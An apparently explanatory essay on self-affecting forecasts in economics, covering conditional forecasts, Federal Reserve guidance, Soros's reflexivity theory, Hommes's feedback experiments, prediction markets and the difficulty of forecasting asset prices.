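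The forecast of 0% does better because it makes the event almost certain not to happen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Someone who wants accurate forecasts would welcome it in this case, but people may have good reasons to want the event to happen. In the growth example, the perfectly accurate forecast of 0% reduced growth by a percentage point.

### A separate forecast for each response

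Forecasters can avoid the problem created by the government's threshold without using randomness. They can publish two conditional forecasts: growth will be 3% if the government cuts taxes, and −1% if it does not. Both remain correct whatever the government decides after reading them.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses Covid-19 as an example. Suppose officials order social distancing whenever forecasters give a large wave of infections a probability above 50%. If distancing always prevents the wave and nothing else does, no unconditional probability is correct. But forecasters can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it. Forecasts of temperatures for different levels of emissions are conditional in the same way. Forecasters can also predict only a short time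 ahead, before any change in policy could have much effect, as some did during the pandemic.

Conditional forecasts solve the problem only if publication affects the outcome solely through the condition. Suppose households also react to the forecast, so that when the published forecast for growth without a tax cut is F percent, actual growth without a tax cut is −1 + 0.5F percent. A forecast of −1% then leads to growth of −1.5% if the government doesn't cut taxes. The forecasters again have to find a fixed point, a forecast that equals the growth that follows it, which here is −2%.

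Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe a similar difficulty in bank lending. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank can allow for this by forecasting the risk at each interest rate. But customers may also learn what affects their score in the bank's model and change their payment patterns to improve it, so the relationships in the bank's old data no longer hold.

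A condition can also fail when policymakers know something the forecaster does not. Suppose the government considers both the published forecast and its own confidential data. After a mildly gloomy forecast, it cuts taxes only if its data are terrible, so growth after the cut tends to be poor. After a very gloomy forecast, it cuts taxes regardless of its data, so growth after the cut tends to be better. The correct forecast of growth after a tax cut therefore depends on which forecast the economist published. Boeken and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about how people react, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the condition blocks every such connection between the forecast and the outcome.

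Forecasters may also have a reason to lie about the option they do not want the government to choose. Suppose growth is certain to be 2% with a tax cut, and equally likely to be 1% or 5% without one. An honest forecaster says growth will average 3% without the tax cut, so the government leaves taxes alone and the forecast misses by two points. If the forecaster instead lies and says growth will be 1% without the tax cut, the government cuts taxes, growth is exactly 2%, and nobody can check the false forecast. Boeken and colleagues show that the usual rules for scoring forecasts generally stop rewarding honesty when forecasts influence outcomes. One remedy is to base the forecaster's reward partly on how well things turn out for the decision-maker. In this example, a forecaster paid according to growth would prefer to tell the truth.

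### Forecasts inside a central bank

Central banks routinely deal with this feedback. Their staff forecast inflation, and policymakers use the forecasts to set interest rates, which then affect inflation. The staff can make a conditional forecast by assuming a path for interest rates, or an unconditional one by predicting what the policymakers will do. The Federal Reserve's staff combine the two approaches by assuming a path that partly reflects their judgement of what policymakers are likely to do.

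Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu found in *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) that unconditional forecasts of this kind can be wrong on average even when the staff are honest and care only about accuracy. Suppose inflation will be 4% if the central bank does nothing, and the bank's target is 2%. If the bank always lowers inflation by the gap between the forecast and the target, the correct forecast is 3%, because the bank then responds to a one-point gap by lowering inflation from 4% to 3%.

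Now suppose the policymakers are equally likely to do nothing and to lower inflation by twice the gap. After a forecast of 3%, inflation will be either 4% or 2%. The forecast is right on average, and its average squared error is 1. After a forecast of 2.8%, inflation will be either 4% or 2.4%, which averages 3.2%. This forecast is too low on average, but its average squared error is only 0.8. When the forecast is closer to the target, any policy response is smaller, so the two possible inflation rates are closer together. Staff who want to minimise their squared error should therefore move their forecasts towards the target.

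This could explain some odd features of the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu looked at year-ahead forecasts over successive ten-year periods and found that they were too high on average in some periods and too low in others. In periods ending between the mid-1980s and early 1990s, a forecast one point higher went with inflation about one point higher, as it should. In periods ending in the mid-2000s, higher forecasts went with lower inflation, and later there was no clear relationship.

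Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that such patterns do not imply that forecasters are irrational, though economists have often taken them as evidence of it. They do not claim that feedback is the only explanation. Their model can produce many different patterns, depending on how strongly and how predictably the central bank reacts, so its ability to produce the observed one is fairly weak evidence that feedback was the cause. The model implies that this bias would shrink if central banks made their reactions more predictable.

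### Projections that match the target

The Federal Reserve also publishes projections by the officials who set interest rates. In *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Steil and Schuster (August 2026) found that the median projection of inflation two or three years ahead is always almost exactly 2%, the Fed's target. They conclude that the projections describe where officials want inflation to go, rather than where it is likely to be. At worst, they argue, the projections hide how uncertain inflation is and what the Fed would do if controlling it conflicted with maximum employment.

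The assumptions behind the projections probably explain much of this pattern. Each official assumes the interest-rate policy that he or she thinks appropriate, and few would call a policy appropriate if they expected it to miss the inflation target three years later. The projections are therefore conditional forecasts, and the assumed policy almost determines the result. They provide little evidence about the officials' skill as forecasters, but Steil and Schuster are right that the public learns little from them about future inflation.

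Publishing 2% every time may still help bring inflation back to 2%, because firms that believe it will return to that level have less reason to raise their own prices by more. How much it helps depends on whether people believe the Fed will do what is necessary.

### Guidance that predicts and guidance that commits

Central banks influence the economy partly through what people expect them to do next. They can shape those expectations through forward guidance, which means public statements about their likely future interest rates. Suppose a central bank's interest rate is 0% this year and investors expect it to be 2% next year. A two-year loan will then cost about 1% a year, the average of the two. If the bank persuades investors that next year's rate will be only 1%, the cost of a two-year loan immediately falls to about 0.5% a year.

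Economists call guidance Delphic, after the oracle at Delphi, when it is a prediction, such as a central bank saying that it expects to keep rates low because it expects the economy to be weak. They call it Odyssean when it is a commitment, such as a promise to keep rates low even if the economy recovers. The name refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

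A promise and a prediction can have opposite effects even if the bank announces the same path for interest rates. Investors who hear a promise may borrow and spend more, because they expect credit to stay cheap even in good times. Investors who hear a prediction may learn that the bank is pessimistic and cut back, as households did after the gloomy forecast in the growth example. A promise is also hard to make believable, because investors know the bank will want to raise rates to control inflation once the economy recovers.

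A forecast can also become a kind of commitment. Steil argued in the Washington Post in July 2026 that officials who have forecast their own rate decisions have an incentive to vote in line with those forecasts, even when newer data have discredited them. The interest rate forecast would then fulfil itself, possibly harming the economy.

### The Federal Reserve drops its guidance

In June 2026 the Federal Reserve's new chair, Kevin Warsh, removed forward guidance from the statement that announces its interest-rate decision. *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s decision to drop forward guidance* (Rugaber, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the statement shrank from 341 words in April to 132. Warsh also announced five task forces, one of which will review the Fed's communications, including its press conferences and quarterly projections.

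The S&P 500 fell 1.2% that day. The interest rate on two-year government bonds, which closely follows expectations of the Fed's decisions, rose from 4.05% before the meeting to 4.16% the next day. The ten-year rate rose from 4.43% to 4.49%, then fell back. These movements fit the prediction that less guidance will make markets more volatile, but a single meeting is weak evidence because investors were also reacting to other news that day.

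Guidance had become steadily more detailed since the financial crisis of 2008. Under Alan Greenspan, whom Warsh often cites as a model, the Fed issued its first post-meeting statement in February 1994. It announced the first rise in interest rates in five years. The rise surprised investors, and the Dow Jones share index fell by 2.4%. Later chairs signalled their next moves clearly enough that markets largely anticipated them.

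The main argument for guidance is that it lets the Fed influence long-term interest rates before it changes its own rate, and keeps those rates steadier. George Pearkes, an investment strategist whom Rugaber interviewed, expected mortgage rates to be perhaps a quarter of a point higher without guidance. Guidance may matter more in a crisis, when it can calm markets. Removing guidance from the statement doesn't stop the 18 other members of the Fed's rate-setting committee from giving speeches, and investors are likely to study those speeches more closely for hints.

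Critics of guidance argue that events often overturn it and that it can tie officials to outdated plans. Steil, who supported Warsh's decision, also cited decades of evidence that officials' inflation forecasts have been less accurate than the private sector's, which makes them a poor basis for telling investors where interest rates will go.

David Andolfatto, a former economist at the St. Louis Fed, agreed with dropping forward guidance but wanted Warsh to replace it with a contingency plan. The Fed would explain how it intended to react to unexpected events or persistent inflation, without predicting which would happen. A shock would not make the plan wrong, which is also the main advantage of a conditional forecast. The plan could also help other forecasters, such as those at the OECD, who have to predict the Fed's decisions to predict American growth.

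Warsh wants investors to form their own view of interest rates from economic data, so that the Fed can learn from market prices. He called these prices "probably the most important source of information" for central bankers. If investors just follow the Fed's guidance, the Fed learns little from market prices, so removing the guidance could make them more informative.

But feedback can limit what the Fed learns even if the Fed says nothing. In 1997 Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford studied a central bank that relies on private forecasts of inflation, and argued that there may be no equilibrium in which the forecasts are informative. Suppose the bank responds to every forecast above 2% by bringing inflation back to exactly 2%. Forecasters who understand this will always predict 2%, whatever they know about the economy, and the bank will have nothing to respond to. Market prices could become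 uninformative in the same way if investors became confident enough in the Fed's reaction.

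## Reflexivity: how beliefs move prices and prices move beliefs

Beliefs can change the economy even if nobody publishes a forecast. When investors become more optimistic about a company, they bid up its shares, which makes it easier for the company to raise money, expand and buy its rivals. The company's growth then partly justifies the investors' optimism. The investor George Soros called this two-way influence reflexivity and built a theory of financial markets around it in his 1987 book The Alchemy of Finance.

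### Fallibility and reflexivity

As a student at the London School of Economics, Soros chose the philosopher Karl Popper as his tutor. Popper taught that nobody can be certain a scientific theory is true. The economics Soros was learning assumed that everyone had perfect knowledge, and he began to doubt it.

*Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014) starts from two propositions. The first, fallibility, is that people never perfectly understand the situations they take part in. They can know individual facts, but their overall view is biased, inconsistent or both. The second, reflexivity, is that these imperfect views change the situation because people act on them.

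He explains reflexivity with two functions of thinking. One is cognitive, in which people try to understand the world and it affects their thoughts, and the other is manipulative, in which they try to change the world and their thoughts affect it. Saying that it is raining involves only the cognitive function, because the statement is true or false whatever anyone believes. But when someone says "I love you", the other person's response may change the speaker's feelings, and so whether the statement is true.

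Soros claimed that investors' bias can sometimes change the fundamentals, such as a company's earnings, as well as the price. Many readers took him to mean only that psychology influences markets, an idea he called trite in a 1994 speech to economists, posted online as *The Theory of Reflexivity* (2004).

Soros distinguishes negative feedback, which brings beliefs and reality closer together, from positive feedback, which drives them further apart. A bubble needs a real trend and a misconception about that trend. As more investors notice the trend, their buying strengthens it, which seems to confirm the misconception. If both survive a setback, confidence grows until expectations are far out of line with reality. In a twilight period, people keep buying although many have stopped believing. Finally the trend reverses and reinforces itself in the other direction. The crash is usually much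 quicker than the boom, because falling prices force people who borrowed to sell.

### The conglomerate boom, step by step

When Soros first proposed the theory, he used the example of the late-1960s boom in American conglomerates, companies that own businesses in unrelated industries. These conglomerates increased their earnings per share by buying other companies with their own overpriced shares.

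Suppose a conglomerate earns $10 million a year and has 10 million shares, so it earns $1 per share. Most companies' shares sell for 10 times earnings, but investors expect this one to grow quickly, so they pay 30 times earnings, or $30. The conglomerate then buys an ordinary company that also earns $10 million. It pays 10 times earnings, or $100 million, by issuing 3.33 million shares at $30 each. The conglomerate now earns $20 million on 13.33 million shares, or $1.50 per share. Earnings per share have risen by 50%, although neither business has improved.

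Investors see the growth they expected and keep paying 30 times earnings, so the share price rises to $45. The next year, the conglomerate uses shares at this price to buy companies that earn $20 million.

| | Earnings | Shares | Earnings per share | Price at 30 times earnings | Price at 10 times earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10 million | 10 million | $1.00 | $30.00 | $10.00 |
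| After the first purchase | $20 million | 13.3 million | $1.50 | $45.00 | $15.00 |
| After the second purchase | $40 million | 17.8 million | $2.25 | $67.50 | $22.50 |

The trend is the growth in earnings per share, which is real. The misconception is that this growth would continue without the high share price. To keep earnings per share growing by 50% a year, the conglomerate has to double in size every year, and in the eleventh year it would need to buy companies that together earn $10 billion. When it can no longer find enough companies to buy, growth stops. If investors go back to paying 10 times earnings, the price falls from $67.50 to $22.50. More purchases would then add nothing to earnings per share, because the conglomerate's own shares are no more expensive than those of the companies it buys.

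The last column shows what is distinctive about Soros's theory: investors' mistakes can make a company's shares more valuable. Valued like an ordinary company, the conglomerate was worth $10 per share before the boom and $22.50 after it. The gain came at the expense of the people who accepted overpriced shares as payment.

The real conglomerate boom ended worse than this. In the lecture transcript *Financial Markets*, Soros (2012) says that problems the conglomerates had hidden came to light and their earnings collapsed. The president of one told him, "I have no audience to play to." Soros says the turning point came when another conglomerate, Leasco, failed to take over a large New York bank.

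Soros finds the same pattern in lending. Banks decide how much they can safely lend against a house as if its value were independent of their lending, but easier lending raises house prices. In the 1970s, banks judged countries such as Brazil by ratios like debt to national output. Their loans improved those ratios, which encouraged them to lend more, until the Federal Reserve raised interest rates and a debt crisis broke out in 1982.

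### Beauty contests, formulas and unforeseeable change

In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a set of photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average, so a clever reader picks the faces that others will pick, knowing that the others are doing the same. This explains how a share price can stop reflecting a company's prospects. But votes in the contest do not change the faces, whereas a high share price in the conglomerate boom helped a company raise its earnings per share by paying for acquisitions with its stock.

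The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied cases in which economic theories change the economy they describe, which he called performativity. His best-known example is the Black–Scholes formula of 1973 for pricing options. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price, and the formula calculates its value from the share price, the set price, the time left, the interest rate and how much the share price fluctuates. At first, option prices in Chicago often differed a good deal from the formula. Traders then began to carry sheets of calculated prices and trade on the differences, and within a few years the formula fitted well. Since the stock market crash of 1987, however, traders have charged more for protection against large falls than the formula implies. Patomäki's *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy* gives another example, in which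 the theory that markets are efficient inspired funds that track a share index.

A theory that becomes truer because people use it is like a self-fulfilling forecast. Soros is mostly concerned with beliefs that become partly true for a while and then fail, and people can hold such beliefs without having a theory.

*Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory* (2013), by Roman Frydman and Michael Goldberg, takes up a different part of Soros's argument. The economist Frank Knight had distinguished risk, where people know the probability of each outcome, from uncertainty, where they do not. Frydman and Goldberg trace many failures of modern models to the assumption that people face only risk. For example, a model may allow investors to switch between optimism and pessimism, but the economist still lists both states in advance and gives a probability for each switch. They argue that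 nobody can fully specify in advance how people will change the way they forecast. Their alternative, imperfect knowledge economics, puts only qualitative limits on these changes. It may assume, for example, that investors usually revise their methods gradually. Such a model can predict that prices will swing widely around their usual values, but not when a swing will end.

### What rational models already contain

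An important objection economists raise against Soros is that models with rational expectations can also include feedback from beliefs to fundamentals. Suppose a company is worth $50 a share if it can raise new capital and $20 if it cannot, and that it can raise capital only if its shares trade above $30. If investors expect the shares to be worth $50, they pay $50, the company raises the capital, and they are right. If they expect $20, the company cannot raise the capital, and they are also right. Since at least the 1980s, economists have used models with several equilibria like these to explain bank runs and currency crises.

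This example also contradicts Soros's claim that there would be no reflexivity without fallibility. In the example, investors' beliefs determine what the company is worth even though nobody makes a mistake.

In Soros's defence, such models often do not explain which equilibrium will occur or how an economy moves from one to another. Soros is most interested in that movement, and he thinks people are systematically wrong during it. Investors who understood where the conglomerates' growth came from would not have seen it as a reason to pay 30 times earnings. So the dispute is partly over the factual question of whether investors in a boom make the same mistake together.

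Critics also complain that the theory makes few predictions that could turn out to be false, and Soros concedes much of this. He says the stages of a bubble come in a predictable order, but their length is unpredictable and a government can stop the sequence at any point. His model also cannot predict whether a boom will survive a setback. He expected the emerging-market crisis of 1997 and 1998 to end what he called a super-bubble in credit, but by his account the bubble lasted until 2008. In 1994 he said that reflexivity matters only from time to time. Without a rule for when it matters, the theory fits both calm markets and bubbles.

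Soros replies that he tests his ideas by betting on them. He compares his expectations with market prices, and he loses money if he is wrong. His record is impressive, but we can't tell from it how much of his success came from the theory rather than his judgement. He says the approach worked for him in traded markets but not in private companies. He has also argued that his theory must be right if the theory of efficient markets is wrong, but both could be wrong.

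A better reply is to model the feedback precisely and test the model. Soros has said that much depends on whether economists can do this. Cars Hommes and his colleagues in Amsterdam have done it for part of the theory.

### Laboratory markets in which forecasts set the price

In a 2003 experiment, Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues divided 78 people, mostly students, into 13 markets of six (*Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, 2004; published in a journal as *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, 2009). In each of 50 periods, everyone forecast their market's next price, and a computer calculated that price from the average of the six forecasts. A perfect forecast earned half a euro, and less accurate ones earned less. Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not other people's forecasts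 or the equation that set the price.

Six of the markets had negative feedback and seven had positive feedback:

- Negative: price = 60 − 0.95 × (average forecast − 60) + a small random shock
- Positive: price = 60 + 0.95 × (average forecast − 60) + a small random shock

The exact slopes were −20/21 and +20/21. In both kinds of market, 60 is the only forecast that is correct on average if everyone makes it.

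The negative markets represent a crop. A higher expected price leads to a larger harvest, which lowers the actual price, as in the strawberry market with a planting season, where the slope was exactly −1. The positive markets represent an asset such as a share. Investors who expect a high price tomorrow want to buy today, which raises today's price.

The asset's slope of 20/21 comes from an interest rate of 5%. If investors can earn 5% elsewhere, an increase of 1 in the price they expect next period is worth 1/1.05, or about 0.95, to them now. The asset pays an average dividend of 4 per period, of which investors require 1 as compensation for risk. The remaining 3 per period is worth 3/0.05, or 60, which is the asset's fundamental value. At lower interest rates, the slope would be even closer to 1.

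In the markets with negative feedback, prices jumped around for a few periods and then settled near 60, in most cases well before the tenth period. In the markets with positive feedback, prices usually swung slowly above and below 60. The swings seemed to be shrinking in most of these markets, but prices in many of them had not settled near 60 by the end.

Participants in the positive markets, by contrast, agreed with each other sooner, but on the wrong price. At least four of the six people in every positive market had come within 5% of the market price by the fourth period, while the negative markets took until the eighth.

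To see why, suppose everyone forecasts 50. In a negative market, the price is then 69.5, an error nobody can miss. If everyone next forecasts the midpoint between 50 and that price, 59.8, the new price is about 60.2, so the market nearly reaches equilibrium in two steps. In a positive market, the forecast of 50 gives a price of 50.5. The error is about as large as a typical random shock, so participants have little reason to think they are wrong. Hommes (2013), in *Reflexivity, Expectations Feedback and almost Self-fulfilling Equilibria*, calls such forecasts almost self-fulfilling. Most participants in both kinds of market earned close to the maximum, even when the price was far from 60.

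Hommes sees the results as a partial answer to whether Soros or Muth was right. Muth had argued that differences between people's expectations hardly matter unless their errors are strongly correlated. In the negative markets, forecasts differed at first and the errors largely cancelled, so the price reached 60 before the participants agreed. In the positive markets, the errors were strongly correlated and did not cancel. Muth's main example was a crop market, where his theory worked well.

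### Why trend-followers keep prices swinging

The swings come from positive feedback combined with people expecting recent price changes to continue. If everyone instead forecasts that the next price will equal the last one, the price's distance from 60 shrinks by about 5% each period and the price never overshoots.

Let x(t) be the distance of the price from its fundamental value in period t. If everyone expects the last change to continue at g times its size, then, ignoring random shocks,

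x(t) = 0.95[x(t−1) + g(x(t−1) − x(t−2))].

Suppose the price is 10 above its fundamental value in one period and 12 above it in the next. With g = 1, people forecast a distance of 14, so the actual distance is 0.95 × 14 = 13.3. They then forecast 14.6 and get 13.9. Next they forecast 14.4 and get 13.7, so the price has started to fall without any bad news. Each forecast is slightly too high, so the price rises by less each period until it falls. Once it is falling, people expect it to keep falling, and this pushes it below its fundamental value.

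| Strength of trend-following, g | Highest point of the first swing | Lowest point that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 above | Never falls below the fundamental value |
| 1 | 13.9 above | 9.7 below |
| 1.2 | 15.6 above | 42.3 below |

This equation multiplies the size of a swing by the square root of 0.95g each period. When g is 1, that factor is about 0.975, so swings fade by about 2.5% per period. A full swing takes about 28 periods, so each is about half as large as the one before. Swings grow when g is more than about 1.05, because 0.95g is then more than 1. A small difference in how people forecast can therefore determine whether a market's swings fade or grow.

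Trend-following also looks like a good method to the people who use it. If they forecast that the price will be 14 away from its fundamental value and it turns out to be 13.3 away, their error is only 0.7. Someone who knew the fundamental value and forecast an immediate return to it would be wrong by 13.3. Soros said similarly of his own trading, "When I see a bubble forming I rush in to buy". Such buying can make sense for each investor even as it pushes the price further from its fundamental value.

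Real participants follow different rules. Hommes describes a model in which people use four simple rules and tend to switch to those that have recently worked. Two of the rules follow trends, with g equal to 0.4 and 1.3. If these were the only rules, swings would grow if nearly three-quarters of people used the stronger one. But the stronger rule does badly when a trend turns, so people abandon it, which limits the swings. In the crop markets, more than 90% of the simulated forecasters ended up using adaptive expectations, correcting for their past errors, which brought the price to 60. The model fitted the prices in both kinds of market well, although its designers based the rules on those that participants in such experiments seemed to use.

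Forecasters who ignore trends can also steady a market. In related asset experiments, Hommes and his colleagues added computer traders programmed to always predict that the price would return to its fundamental value of 60. Their share of the market grew as the price moved away from 60, but was still only about 10% when the price was 20 away. In the markets Hommes shows, prices stayed fairly close to 60 with these traders. In one market without them, the price rose above 900, more than 15 times the fundamental value, and crashed after nearing the experimenters' limit of 1,000.

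The type of forecaster also matters. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans* (2025) reports on markets of both kinds in which language models made the forecasts. Under positive feedback, GPT-3.5 produced large swings, much as people do, while GPT-4 converged quickly when it had a memory of at least three periods. Both models are old, but the difference between them shows that positive feedback does not always produce long swings.

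These experiments tested only part of Soros's theory, because the fundamental value stayed at 60 whatever the price did. They resemble Keynes's beauty contest more than the conglomerate boom. Letting prices affect the fundamental value could make a market much less stable. Suppose each extra 1 in the expected price also raised the dividend by 0.06, for example because the company could raise money more cheaply. The slope would then be 1.06/1.05, slightly more than 1, so any gap between the price and 60 would grow even if nobody followed trends.

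There is some evidence of similar behaviour in a real market. Hommes and a colleague fitted a model with two types of investor to American share prices from 1950 to 2012. One type expected the gap between prices and fundamental value to shrink by about 5% per quarter, and the other expected it to grow by 3.5%. They estimated that the second type became so common during the internet bubble of the late 1990s that the gap temporarily became self-reinforcing. This result depends on their assumption that fundamental value is a constant multiple of dividends. If investors had good reasons to pay a higher multiple in the 1990s, part of the rise attributed to trend-following would have been justified.

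### Do prediction markets change the events they predict?

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of roughly 60%. If donors stop giving to a candidate because the price has fallen, the candidate's real chances fall too. But the feedback could also be negative, for example if a candidate's supporters see a high price and don't bother to vote.

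Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that prediction market prices can influence events under certain conditions. Many people may privately doubt a candidate, but when they see from a public price that others share their doubts, they can act together. He expects the effect to be stronger on donors, journalists and party leaders than on ordinary voters. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, the market probability that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to about 50% by the next day, and it became part of the discussion of whether he should.

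Nechepurenko uses an index to identify the price changes most likely to influence people. The index multiplies three numbers: how far a price change persists, how one-sided the trading is, and how widely the trading is spread across traders. He applied it to three events that moved the price of a contract on Trump's victory.

| Event in 2024 | Immediate change in price | Change after four hours | Index |
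|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between Biden and Trump | +11.1 cents | +2.0 cents | 0.15 |
| Attempt to assassinate Trump | +10.9 cents | +10.9 cents | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −3.9 cents | −2.0 cents | 0.22 |

By this measure, the price change after the assassination attempt should have had the most influence. But the index does not measure whether anyone changed their behaviour. Nechepurenko also had no data on how concentrated the trading was, so he assumed it was moderate in all three cases. The price change would also have lasted if the event itself had permanently improved Trump's chances and the market had no influence. Earlier research he cites found that the effects of public forecasts on behaviour are mixed and often overstated.

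A better test would use price changes unrelated to news, such as those caused by one wealthy trader placing a very large bet. If donations or polls then moved in the same direction, the price change would be a plausible cause.

Even a real effect might be too weak to sustain itself. Suppose a rise of 10 points in a candidate's market probability added 0.1 percentage points to their share of the vote. In an even race where the final share typically differs from the polls by 2 points, this would raise the candidate's chance of winning by about 2 points, a slope of about 0.2, compared with 0.95 in the laboratory asset markets. After an unjustified rise of 10 points, the price would still be about 8 points too high, and traders who noticed could profit by betting against it.

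## Why the direction of market prices is hard to forecast

Traders in shares, currencies and commodities also bet against prices they think are wrong, and their bets move those prices. This competition is the main reason the direction of market prices is hard to forecast.

### What competition does to a good forecast

Suppose a share costs $100 and traders learn that it will be worth $110 tomorrow. They all want to buy, and nobody who has heard the news will sell for much less than $110, so the price jumps today, perhaps to $109.90. Anyone who then buys on a correct forecast of $110 gains only 10 cents a share, which barely covers the cost of trading.

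Traders usually know only probabilities. If a share is equally likely to be worth $100 or $120 tomorrow, they will pay about $110 today. The price will then rise or fall by about $10, and nobody can predict which, even though traders have used everything they know.

Paul Samuelson gave this argument a mathematical form in 1965, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (reprinted 2015). Consider a futures contract, in which people agree a price now for wheat to be delivered later. If Pₜ is the contract's price today, S is what the wheat will be worth on delivery, and Iₜ is what traders know today, he assumed that

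Pₜ = E[S | Iₜ].

Tomorrow's price will then be tomorrow's best forecast of S. If traders already expected that forecast to be higher than today's, today's forecast would be too low and they would raise it at once. It follows that

E[Pₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = Pₜ.

Mathematicians call such a series a martingale. Its changes are uncorrelated with past changes, so charts of past prices do not help predict its direction. Samuelson also allowed for a constant average rate of gain, which shares need to attract investors. Knowing this rate hardly helps with daily forecasts, because a gain of 8% a year is about 0.03% a day, while share indexes often move by 1% in a day.

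The result assumes that traders have rational expectations and that the return they require does not vary. In *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, Sims (1980) pointed out that prices in a competitive market need not be martingales. For example, if investors are more afraid of losses in a recession, they may buy shares only at prices low enough to give unusually high returns later. Miller (1979), in *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory*, questioned another assumption, that speculators can easily sell short (sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less). If they can't, pessimists have no way to push down a price that is too high.

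Eugene Fama's review *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) made the idea central to finance. Fama called a market efficient if its prices fully reflect the available information. The weak form of the hypothesis covers only past prices, the semi-strong form covers all public information, and the strong form covers private information as well. Testing any of them requires an assumption about the returns investors want. If shares predictably return 10% in some years and 6% in others, traders may be ignoring information, or they may be demanding an extra 4 percentage points for bearing more risk.

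### Why some predictability should remain

If prices reflected all information, nobody would have a reason to collect it. Suppose a survey of a gold mine costs $50,000. If the mine's share price already reflects what the survey would find, an investor who pays for it loses $50,000. So nobody pays. But then the price doesn't reflect what the survey would find, and an investor who did pay for it could make a large profit.

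In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz modelled a market for an asset that returns θ + ε. Traders can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who do not pay try to infer θ from the price. The supply of the asset also varies randomly, so they cannot tell whether a high price comes from a high θ or a small supply. Without this random variation, the price would reveal θ completely, and the market would have no equilibrium if c were small enough.

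With noise, people pay for the information until doing so is no better than free-riding on the price. As long as some traders pay and others do not,

1 − ρ² = (exp(2ac) − 1)/n,

where ρ² is the share of the variation in θ that the price reveals, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by that of ε. If n is 1 and ac is 0.05, the price reveals 89% of the variation. Doubling the cost lowers this to 78%. More noise makes no difference, because it makes the information more profitable and more people buy it.

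Forecasts based on cheap information, such as past prices, should therefore earn almost nothing, while those that need expensive research should earn roughly enough to pay for it.

### Exchange rates

In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983), Meese and Rogoff tested three leading theories of exchange rates against several statistical methods and the random walk forecast, which predicts that the rate will stay where it is. They re-estimated the models every month from November 1976 and forecast up to a year ahead.

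They also gave the three theories a large advantage by using the actual future values of interest rates, national income and the other influences, which no real forecaster would have had. In Wren-Lewis's equation for output, this would be like knowing every X in advance and needing only the right values of b. Even so, none of the theories consistently beat the assumption of no change. The table shows typical (root mean squared) errors a year ahead for versions of the theories that used price levels instead of money supplies.

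| Dollar exchange rate | No change | Best of the three theories |
|---|---|---|
| German mark | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| Japanese yen | 18.3% | 20.6% |
| British pound | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| Average of many currencies | 8.7% | 9.5% |

The simple rule also forecast poorly, with a typical error of 18% for the yen. Among the possible reasons for the theories' failure, Meese and Rogoff suggested that oil shocks and new policies had changed the underlying relationships, and that their own measure of expected inflation was poor.

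In *Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think*, Engel, Mark and West argue that beating a random walk is too strict a test, because even a good model should usually have little power to forecast exchange rates. If today's rate already reflects the interest rates that traders expect, only surprises will move it. This defence is weaker against Meese and Rogoff's test, which gave the models data on many of the surprises, though not on what traders expected to happen afterwards.

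More recently, Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, found that a standard model fits the dollar's movements in this century very well, although it fitted poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s. They credit central banks' adoption of inflation targets for the improvement. Their result is about explaining exchange rates, and forecasting them is still difficult. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026) applied machine learning to the rate between the Canadian and American dollars and largely agreed with Meese and Rogoff's results. The models relied mostly on the latest rates, so they had learned something close to the simple rule.

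### Stock market returns

The usual benchmark for stock market forecasts is the average past return. *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Welch and Goyal, 2008) tested the variables academics had proposed as predictors of how much more American shares would return than safe government debt. Most had predicted poorly for 30 years and would not have helped an investor who had only the information available at the time.

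Researchers measure such forecasts with the out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the forecast)/(sum of squared errors of the past average).

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, replied to Goyal and Welch that sensible investors would have rejected some of the forecasts. In the early 1930s, for example, shares were very cheap relative to earnings, but a statistical model fitted to earlier data linked such low prices to low returns, and so predicted that shares would do worse than safe debt. Campbell and Thompson ignored any predictor whose estimated effect had the wrong sign, and replaced negative forecasts with zero. Most of the predictors then beat the past average slightly. The ratio of ten-year average earnings to share prices, for instance, had a monthly R² of 0.43%, where a positive value means that the forecast beat the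 average.

An R² of 0.5% barely helps a forecaster. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5%, it reduces the typical error from 5% to 4.99%. If returns and forecasts are normally distributed, the forecaster will correctly predict whether next month's return will be above average about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It would take roughly 160 years of monthly forecasts to distinguish that record from luck.

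An investor could find the same R² valuable. In Campbell and Thompson's data, the monthly return on shares above that of safe debt averaged 0.108 times its standard deviation (a Sharpe ratio of 0.108). With a standard deviation of 5%, the average is 0.54% a month. If the R² is 0.5%, the forecast has a standard deviation of √0.005 × 5%, or about 0.35%, so it is usually between 0.2% and 0.9%. The investor can hold more shares when the forecast is high and fewer when it is low.

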